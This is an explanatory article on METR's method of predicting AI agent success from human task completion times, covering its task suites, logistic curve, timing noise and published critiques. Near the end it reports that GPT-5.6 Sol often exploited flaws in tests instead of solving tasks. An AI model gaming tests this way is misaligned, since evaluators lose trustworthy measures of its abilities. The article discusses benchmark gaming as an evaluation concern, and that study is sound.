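# Human task completion time as a predictor of AI success

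## How is an AI's success predicted from the time people need?

Human completion time is the time a suitably skilled person needs to finish a task. Since 2025, researchers who test AI systems have used it to measure how hard a task is. They time people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's successes to the human times. The curve estimates how likely the model is to complete a task that takes a person a given time, such as an hour.

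Most of the systems in this research are agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools: it issues a command, reads the output and picks its next step, until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Many of the newer agents run on reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the organisation behind most of the measurements, explains in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* why it uses human time to gauge how hard a task is for an agent: agents often have the skill or knowledge for each step but fail when they have to string many steps together. Tasks that take people longer usually have more steps.

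Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed grading AI systems by comparing them with human experts who have a fixed amount of time. A "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) would beat most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t, so a one-second AGI would have to beat them at trivia questions and at recognising objects. A year later, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) compared human times with model results in cybersecurity. Its 40 tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams exploit planted weaknesses to retrieve a secret string. The first team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. Working without hints, agents built on eight models had some success on 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes, and solved none of the tasks with a longer one. The 11-minute cut-off is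 based on the fastest team's time, not a typical professional's, and each agent had a single attempt of at most 15 steps, which may have made the cut-off sharper. In 2025, METR replaced this kind of cut-off with a curve.

### The tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), nearly all from three groups. The shortest tasks belong to SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single-step items that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One item, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these items so that the scale would cover early models such as GPT-2.

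HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from 1 minute to 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes 1 minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples from which to infer the rules, takes 56 minutes. One 8-hour task is to write custom code for graphics processors so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times as fast. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as cutting the running time of a training script without changing its behaviour. METR rates each of these at 8 hours.

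The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Of these, 31 take people 8 hours or more, compared with 14 in the original suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that 157 of the tasks are from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench. Task times span nearly 17 doublings, from 1 second to 30 hours, but few tasks fall between the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, and most HCAST tasks, which take at least several minutes.

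METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current results, defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

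METR pays professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at the tasks, called baselines. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human completion time is the geometric mean of the successful baselines. (The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.) For RE-Bench, baseliners instead had a fixed 8 hours, and their average score became the pass mark. Where METR has no usable baseline, it estimates the time, and both the baselines and the estimates contain considerable error. Baseliners also start each task without prior context. METR therefore advises reading "a two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project well might need far less.

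The agents receive the same instructions and much the same tools. In the 2025 study, each agent made about eight attempts at each task. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. Each agent then has a success rate on each task, which is paired with the human time for that task.

### The curve

METR then fits the following curve to each agent's results:

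$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The chance that the agent completes a task is p, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Large positive numbers give values near 1, large negative numbers give values near 0, and zero gives one half. Fitting gives values of h and β for each agent, where h is the human completion time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

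The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. With natural logarithms, the model becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The predicted odds of success depend on h and t only through their ratio, so doubling the human time divides the odds by the same factor whether the task grows from 1 minute to 2 or from 4 hours to 8. This is a strong assumption about very different kinds of work, and other curves fit the data about as well, including some that don't make it.

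METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the agent's actual record of passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into task families and gives each task in a family of n the weight 1/√n, which keeps large families from dominating the fit. Sixteen crosswords then count for as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the values. The resulting interval for h often extends a factor of two in either direction.

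Until March 2026, the fit also included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so h and β are less independent than they appear in the formula. When an agent passes most of the suite, few tasks are longer than h to constrain the curve, so a change in slope also changes h.

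### Horizons

The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which an agent's fitted chance of success is one half. In the formula it is simply h, because when t equals h the difference of the logarithms is zero. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance is 80%. Setting the odds to 4 and solving for t gives, again with natural logarithms,

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

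Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different 80% horizons because the slope appears in the exponent. The shallower the slope, the shorter the 80% horizon is relative to the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the models they studied.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in much less time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

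Measuring a horizon also requires tasks of about the same length. No task in the current suite exceeds 30 hours, and METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### A worked example

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, each doubling divides its odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The slope is per doubling because the logarithms in the formula have base 2, so log h − log t is the number of doublings from t to h.

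A 15-minute task is two doublings below the 60-minute horizon, so the number inside σ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The odds of success are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance. A 4-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the number inside σ is −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes.

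For METR's own example tasks, the same agent would have these chances:

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix the simulation's input files | 9 minutes | 84% |
| Write the data-conversion script | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Speed up the trading tool | 8 hours | 14% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. This agent, with its one-hour horizon, would fail about one in six tasks that take a person 9 minutes and would still complete about one in seven that take 8 hours. The horizon is therefore not a cutoff between tasks the agent will complete and tasks it will fail.

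The slope in this example is realistic. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, gives an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling on METR's software suite. This slope implies an 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues observed. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine both h and β, so for these METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and solves only for the horizon.

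METR's publications don't all use the same logarithm base, so a slope from one may need converting before it is used in another. In the July 2025 analysis, a slope of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of 1.28 in the odds for each doubling of task length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, those slopes are per doubling. The March 2026 formula for the 80% horizon, given above, holds only with natural logarithms. Dividing a per-doubling slope by the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, converts it for use in that formula. A slope of 0.6 in the 2025 analysis therefore becomes about 0.87 in the 2026 formula. Using 0.6 without converting it would give an 80% horizon of 6 minutes instead of 12.

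### The contrast with item response theory

METR borrowed the shape of its curve from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{task}}(\eta - \alpha)\big)$$

where η is the ability of the test-taker and α is the difficulty of the question. A question that nearly everyone gets wrong receives a high α. Nobody has to say beforehand which questions are hard.

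METR fixes the difficulty in advance by setting α equal to the logarithm of the human completion time. Ability is then also the logarithm of a number of minutes, so a horizon can be read as a length of time. METR also assigns the slope to the agent instead of the task. For the 170 tasks and 16 models in the 2025 study, the standard approach would have to estimate about 350 numbers, while METR's estimates 32. Because each agent is fitted separately, adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of the others, whereas in item response theory it can shift the estimated difficulties and therefore every model's estimated ability.

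METR's model fits the data worse than item response theory does, more or less by construction, because it bases a task's difficulty on human time instead of estimating it from the AI models' results. Suppose that a task takes people five minutes and every AI model fails it. Item response theory would rate the task as very hard, which would account for the failures. METR's model would still treat it as a five-minute task, so every failure would count as a prediction error. METR concludes that human time is a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for AI models.

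Yet this rigidity also lets the curve predict success on tasks that no model has attempted. METR's method estimates the probability of success from the time a person takes to complete the task, whereas item response theory can place a new task on its scale only after some models have attempted it. METR's predictions can also be wrong, so researchers can test whether human time predicts AI success in different domains.

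### What a "tight" fit can mean

When people call the relation between human time and AI success tight or loose, they may be referring to how steep the curve is, how much the results scatter around it, or how accurately it predicts success on unseen tasks.

The steeper the slope, the more the odds of success depend on human time. At 1.5 per doubling, the agent with the one-hour horizon would complete 95% of 15-minute tasks and 5% of 4-hour tasks. At 0.25, the figures would be 62% and 38%, and knowing the human time would hardly help predict success. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it have a slope below 0.25, because it considers the link too weak for a horizon to mean much. Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, they are much higher than 0.6.

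Scatter is the distance between the curve and the results on individual tasks. A curve can be right on average and still be far off on most of the tasks it covers. For example, METR at the time put the horizon of an agent running GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve gives the agent a success rate near 50% on all tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that passed each of these tasks on half of its attempts would produce the same curve, with the same slope and horizon, but almost no scatter. The two agents are very different for somebody who wants to predict the result on one particular task. For GPT-5, the 50% mostly reflects not knowing which tasks are easy for the agent, and knowing how long the tasks take people does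 not resolve that.

If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the slope of its fitted success curve depends only on how much real difficulty varies among tasks that take people about the same time. More variation makes the curve flatter. A shallow slope alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is erratic or human times are a poor guide to the tasks' difficulty.

A curve tends to predict the data it was fitted to better than new data, so METR also tests each agent's curve on unseen tasks. It removes one task family, refits the curve to the remaining tasks, and compares the predicted success on the removed family with the actual results. It repeats this for every family and every agent. Removing single tasks would make the test too easy, because an agent's results on a 3×3 crossword are a good guide to its chances on a 5×5 one.

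METR ran this test on the standard curve and a range of alternatives. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models made the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, so a model's own slope on this suite is weak evidence that human time matters more or less for that model than for the others.

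## How reliable are the human times?

METR fits its curve as if each task's human time were exact, so an error in that time misplaces the task on the time axis for every model.

### How METR timed people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors made 558 of them, on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and succeeded in 286. METR's own staff made the other 249, on the very short SWAA tasks. The staff used a custom web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt.

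METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and on HCAST tasks it paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with a measured time had three or four successful attempts each on average. METR had no usable baseline for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those times from similar tasks and from trial runs under looser conditions.

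A baseline also includes time that has little to do with how hard the task is. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information that an AI model often already has, such as how to set up port forwarding.

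### Failed attempts

METR counts only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task, two finish it in 3 and 5 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successes is 3.9 hours, although the other two people worked for twice that time without finishing.

The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme case. Baseliners mostly stopped at 8 hours, so a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one that takes them from 1 to 100 hours.

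METR dropped the failures for two reasons. Using them properly would require estimating, for each task, how the chance of success grows with the time spent, and that takes far more baselines than METR could afford. Many of the failures also had causes that don't apply to AI models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a stuck contractor could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

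If METR computed its baseliners' time horizon the way it computes a model's, counting every failure, the result would be about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to spend up to 8 hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons.

Survival analysis is a compromise between counting the failures in full and ignoring them. It would treat an attempt abandoned after 6 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 6 hours. One of the paper's main authors accepts in a later note for METR that this would lengthen the measured times. He adds that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%. Different conventions are defensible here, so a horizon in hours depends on which ones the researchers picked.

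### How large the random error is

In March 2026, METR compared successful attempts by different people at the same task to measure how much the times vary by chance. It found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6 if the errors are independent, as METR assumes.

METR checked the researchers' estimates on tasks that baseliners later completed. About 80% of the estimates were within 4 times the true length. This check excludes tasks that nobody completed, which are the ones where METR most needs estimates, so the error on those could well be larger.

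The HCAST contributor's own task was one of these. No baseliner completed it, so METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says they reported honestly but distrusts the incentive, and points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one. Still, the long-run trend in horizons hardly changed when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. One likely reason is that the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks, so it made little difference whether a task counted as 10 hours or 18. The accuracy of the estimates matters much more for models that pass many long tasks.

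### What noise does to the fitted curve

Random errors in the human times don't simply cancel out. If an agent completed every task with a true length under 2 hours and failed every longer one, its success rate measured against exact times would drop from 100% to 0% at 2 hours.

Now suppose that each recorded time comes from a single baseline, with the noise that METR measured, and that all task lengths are equally common on a logarithmic scale. About 19% of the tasks recorded at 1 hour really take more than 2 hours, so the agent fails them. About 19% of those recorded at 4 hours really take less than 2, so it passes them. The agent's success rate now declines gradually with recorded time instead of dropping sharply at 2 hours. Its 50% horizon is still 2 hours, because the two kinds of error balance there, but its 80% horizon falls from 2 hours to about 1.

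Real suites contain few very long tasks, and this uneven spread of lengths shifts the 50% horizon as well. A task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose length was overestimated than a longer one whose length was underestimated. When a strong agent passes it, the fit counts this as a success on a 20-hour task.

A simple model shows how large the shift can be. Let x be the logarithm of a task's true length, w the logarithm of its recorded length, and μ the average for the suite. If the true lengths and the errors both follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the expected true length of a task recorded at w is

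$$E[x \mid w] = \mu + r\,(w-\mu), \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{var}(x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)+\operatorname{var}(\text{error})}$$

Here r is the share of the variation in recorded lengths that reflects real differences between tasks. It would be 1 with perfect timing and gets smaller as the noise grows. Putting this expected length into METR's curve gives a fitted slope of about rβ and a fitted 50% horizon of

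$$\log h_{\text{fit}} \approx \mu + \frac{\log h-\mu}{r}$$

Dividing by r pushes every horizon away from the middle of the suite. With r = 0.8 and a suite centred on 1-hour tasks, an agent with a true horizon of 8 hours would appear to have a horizon of about 13.5 hours, and an agent with a true horizon of 15 minutes would appear to have a horizon of 11 minutes. A true horizon of 1 hour would be unchanged.

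The flatter slope also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon of the 1-hour agent in the earlier example would fall from 12 minutes to about 8. For the 8-hour agent, the flatter slope lowers the 80% horizon but the shift in the curve raises it, so the net change is small.

### METR's corrections

METR tried two ways of estimating how much this affects its results. The first was to treat every task rated above 8 hours as an 8-hour task, because several of them probably take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and some remained above 8 hours, so large overestimates of a few long tasks cannot explain the high values. The cap does not correct overestimates of shorter tasks, such as a 2-hour task recorded as taking 6 hours.

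The second method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. METR multiplied the recorded times by random errors, refitted the curve to 200 simulated datasets at each noise level, and tracked how the horizon changed as the noise grew. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

SIMEX lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon but also raised the 80% horizon. This roughly matches the simple model's prediction that the inflation grows as an AI's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

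The effect of removing noise has to be guessed, because nobody has data with less noise than the real data. Even the effect of adding noise was erratic for Opus 4.6. Adding about as much as the data already contain sometimes left the model's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR therefore can't rule out any correction to frontier models' horizons between zero and a 60% reduction.

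SIMEX also corrects only for random error. The analysis did not account for failed baselines, which make long tasks look too short and so bias the estimates in the opposite direction. The net bias for long tasks is unknown.

### Whose time counts?

More baselines would reduce the noise, but they would not settle who the baseliners should be. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The baseliners are certainly not typical programmers. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues expect them to be much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their skill shortens the measured times, though their unfamiliarity with each task lengthens them.

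METR used its own code to test the effect of unfamiliarity. It took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from an internal project and split one in two, making six tasks. The project's maintainers, who know the code well, had already resolved them as part of their normal work. METR then gave issues to outside contractors and to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would any pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it enters the code. A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as is, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small corrections first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

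Four of the six tasks have a time for both groups:

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | GPT-4o, average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | o1, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

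The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the one who worked on Issue 8 still had corrections to make after 113 minutes. The difference in minutes varied much less. Each contractor needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainer, which looks like the time it takes to learn an unfamiliar project. That extra time makes a 5-minute task many times longer but would barely affect the length of a task that takes a week.

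Kwa and colleagues conclude that the contractors' times predict the models' results reasonably well and the maintainers' times do not. The averages bear this out. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling and o1's horizon at the time, 39 minutes, the curve predicts 80% success on the four tasks from the maintainers' times and 33% from the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43. The same calculation gives 76% and 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 0.36, and 56% and 13% for GPT-4o, which averaged 0.09. (An average score is not quite a success rate, but the gap is wide enough for that not to matter.)

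Task by task, the match is much weaker. On Issue 1 and the second part of Issue 9, o1 did about as well as the maintainers' 5 minutes would suggest. Issue 11 was the simplest task for a maintainer, who only had to write simple comments across ten Python files. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the three models failed it in all of their roughly 30 attempts. The curve would give o1 an 86% chance of success on Issue 11 at 5 minutes and a 32% chance at 93 minutes. o1 failed all eight of its attempts, which fits the contractor's time better, but a 32% chance would still lead us to expect some successes.

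Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools and techniques, whereas the models knew these but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore track model success on these tasks without measuring what makes the tasks hard for a model. The study has four tasks and one contractor time for each, which is good evidence that familiarity changes human times by a large factor but weak evidence about how closely contractor time predicts model success.

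METR found a similar gap in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source software. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long a task would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, sorted into four broad bands. METR's contractors tried four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is about 33 minutes, but METR normally converts that band to 3.9 minutes. Two tasks in the 1 to 4 hour band took between 2 and 3 hours, within the annotators' estimate.

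An error that affects only the easy tasks changes the slope as well as the horizon. The two bands are about five doublings apart by the annotators' times (3.9 minutes to 2 hours), but two doublings apart by the contractors' times. The same fall in success between the bands would therefore be less than half as steep per doubling on the annotators' scale. This evidence comes from six tasks, but it is a reason not to compare slopes between benchmarks that time people in different ways.

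### Where measurement runs out

Long tasks are the hardest to time. METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining by the time of the 2025 paper, and one of the paper's authors told the HCAST contributor that METR would probably never obtain baselines for every task. METR reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times, while the rest have estimates.

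The best models now fall in this thinly measured range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, with the strongest models passing almost all of it. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 16 hours or more, beyond the range in which it trusts its own values. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

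In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the suite on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were scored, and trusts neither figure. The higher figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve well past any measured or estimated human time. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

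*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated set of measurements that METR released on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks with estimated human times far beyond those of the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks raise the limit of what the suite can measure, but timing several people on each would cost far more than it did for the first suite. If METR has again estimated most of the long times instead of measuring them, a factor-of-4 error could make a 40-hour task look like a 10-hour or 160-hour one.

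## How closely does human time predict success on software tasks?

On METR's original suite, human completion time accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in how often AI models succeed. Kwa and colleagues got this figure by fitting a straight line through a plot of the tasks. Each point on the plot is one task. Its horizontal position is the logarithm of the human time, and its height is the success rate on that task, averaged over all the models they tested. The line is

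$$y = 0.66 - 0.07x$$

The numbers make sense if x is the number of times task length doubles from one minute. On that reading, average success is 66% on a one-minute task and drops by 7 percentage points with each doubling, to about 25% at one hour. The paper reports an R² of 0.83 on the plot and roughly 0.80 in the text. R² would be 1 if every point lay on the line and 0 if human time didn't help predict success.

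A straight-line fit can't be quite right, because it predicts success rates above 100% for one-second tasks and below zero for 30-hour tasks. It is useful for checking that human times rank the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about how well human time predicts one model's success on one task.

### Why averages fit better than single results

Averaging results across attempts or models raises R² by removing variation that human time can't explain. Suppose human time exactly determined a model's chance of success, at 90% for a third of the tasks, 50% for another third and 10% for the rest. No prediction could be better, yet R² for single attempts would be only 0.43, because an attempt at a 50% task still either passes or fails. Averaging eight attempts per task would raise R² to 0.86, and averaging eight attempts from each of 16 identical models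 would raise it to 0.99.

Real models also differ in which tasks are hard for them, and averaging over models hides much of that too. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's result on each task with the success predicted by that model's own curve. These deviations have an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, so models only partly overlap in which tasks they do unexpectedly well or badly on. If the same correlation holds for the points around the straight line, averaging over 16 models removes nearly 60% of a single model's scatter. An R² of 0.83 for the average would then correspond to about 0.67 for a typical model. This conversion is rough because the paper measures the deviations relative to predicted success.

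The drop of 7 points per doubling is an average across models, and no single model follows it. A model with a slope of 0.6 loses about 15 points over the first doubling beyond its horizon and much less per doubling far from it. In the paper, horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Models therefore start to fail at different task lengths, so the average falls fairly evenly across the whole range.

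METR's charts for individual models show one average success rate for each group of tasks of similar length. This also hides differences between tasks, such as GPT-5 always passing some and always failing others.

### The jump at one minute

Success doesn't decline smoothly across the suite. Kwa and colleagues call the logistic fit "fairly good" but note a jump between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. Their average success rates show how large it is:

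| Model | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo-instruct) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

The task format changes at one minute, along with human time. A SWAA item is a single question, often multiple choice, that the model answers directly, while an HCAST task requires the model to work as an agent. GPT-3.5 could answer questions about software but could hardly operate as an agent, so the change of format probably explains much of its fall from 95% to 1%. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's agent set-up, and the paper gives it a score of zero on every task longer than those in SWAA.

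These old models also lower the average on the right-hand side of the plot. Three of the 16 models score 0% or 1% on HCAST, so the average for an HCAST task can hardly exceed 81%, even if the other 13 always succeed.

### The fit without the shortest tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the straight line fits only the SWAA tasks, and that a line through the longer tasks alone would be almost vertical and fit very badly. A reader tested this by having Claude rerun METR's public code without the SWAA tasks, but checked Claude's work only for plausibility. The slope hardly changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. With HCAST alone, the slope was −0.077 and R² was 0.48. A rank correlation, which measures only whether longer tasks tend to have lower success, also weakened without the SWAA tasks, from −0.90 to −0.71.

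One of the METR paper's authors replied that a shorter range of task lengths lowers R² even when the underlying relation is the same. If every task took people 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the differences between them and R² would be zero. In symbols,

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\operatorname{var}(x)}{b^2\operatorname{var}(x)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

where b is the slope, x is the logarithm of human time, and e is the scatter around the line. For R² to drop from 0.83 to 0.51 with the slope and scatter unchanged, the variance of x has to shrink by a factor of about 4.7. That is plausible, because the SWAA tasks take seconds and most of the others take minutes or hours.

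The author added that METR built SWAA partly for this reason. If longer tasks weren't harder for models, adding very short ones would have lowered R² instead of raising it. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because a gap between two kinds of task can produce a high R² by itself. If models passed nearly all the simple questions and about 30% of the agent tasks, a line through the two clusters would fit well even if human time made no difference within either cluster. The refit is better evidence, since the same slope appears among the longer tasks alone.

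The R² of 0.51 is therefore more relevant for tasks that take minutes to hours. It means that predicting a task's average success from its human time gives a typical error about 30% smaller than guessing the suite's overall average every time. With an R² of 0.83, the error is nearly 60% smaller.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested the relation differently, and the full range also affects its result. It used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's 170 tasks and compared the estimates with the human times. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with estimated difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26.

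This supports METR's choice of a logarithmic scale, but the R² of 0.81 is high because the estimated difficulties pool the results of many models and cover tasks that take humans from seconds to hours. It also leaves more error than readers might expect. If tasks were spread evenly over the suite's nearly 17 doublings of human time, the typical error would be about two doublings, or a factor of four.

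### One to four hours

The main complaint in *How to game the METR plot* is that METR had very few tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025. The best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and only 14 of the original suite's tasks were in that range.

With so few tasks, a fitted curve can miss a model's measured success rates, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model when METR published its results in March 2025. The model succeeded on about 60% (plus or minus 15 percentage points) of the tasks that take people 1 to 2 hours and on none of those that take 2 to 4 hours. METR's fit put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it passed more than half of the tasks just above that length. The failures at 2 to 4 hours pulled the whole curve down, below the margin of error for tasks of half an hour to 2 hours. Yet Kwa and colleagues report that the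 model completed some tasks that take people more than 4 hours.

Only six tasks took humans 2 to 4 hours, and most were capture-the-flag contests in cybersecurity. The critique's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on cybersecurity because those skills could be misused. If so, the 0% reflects the tasks' subject rather than their length. Nothing in the data confirms this, and chance could also explain the result. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts about 29% success on a task of just under 3 hours. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, the chance of it failing all six is about 13%, and higher if the tasks resemble each other. The 0% is therefore weak evidence, both against the curve and about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet handles 3-hour tasks in general.

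The logistic curve hides this shortage because it uses tasks of other lengths to estimate where success crosses 50%. Another reader of the critique re-estimated the horizons using only tasks close to each length and found a similar long-run trend but wider confidence intervals.

The critique's title refers to a further weakness, which is that a developer could train a model on tasks similar to those in HCAST. METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many of those in the 1-to-4-hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. One or two extra successes could then raise the model's measured horizon a lot. The critique doesn't claim that any company does this on purpose, since companies have other reasons to train models on these skills. But human time predicts success less well if training improves models much more in some subjects than in others.

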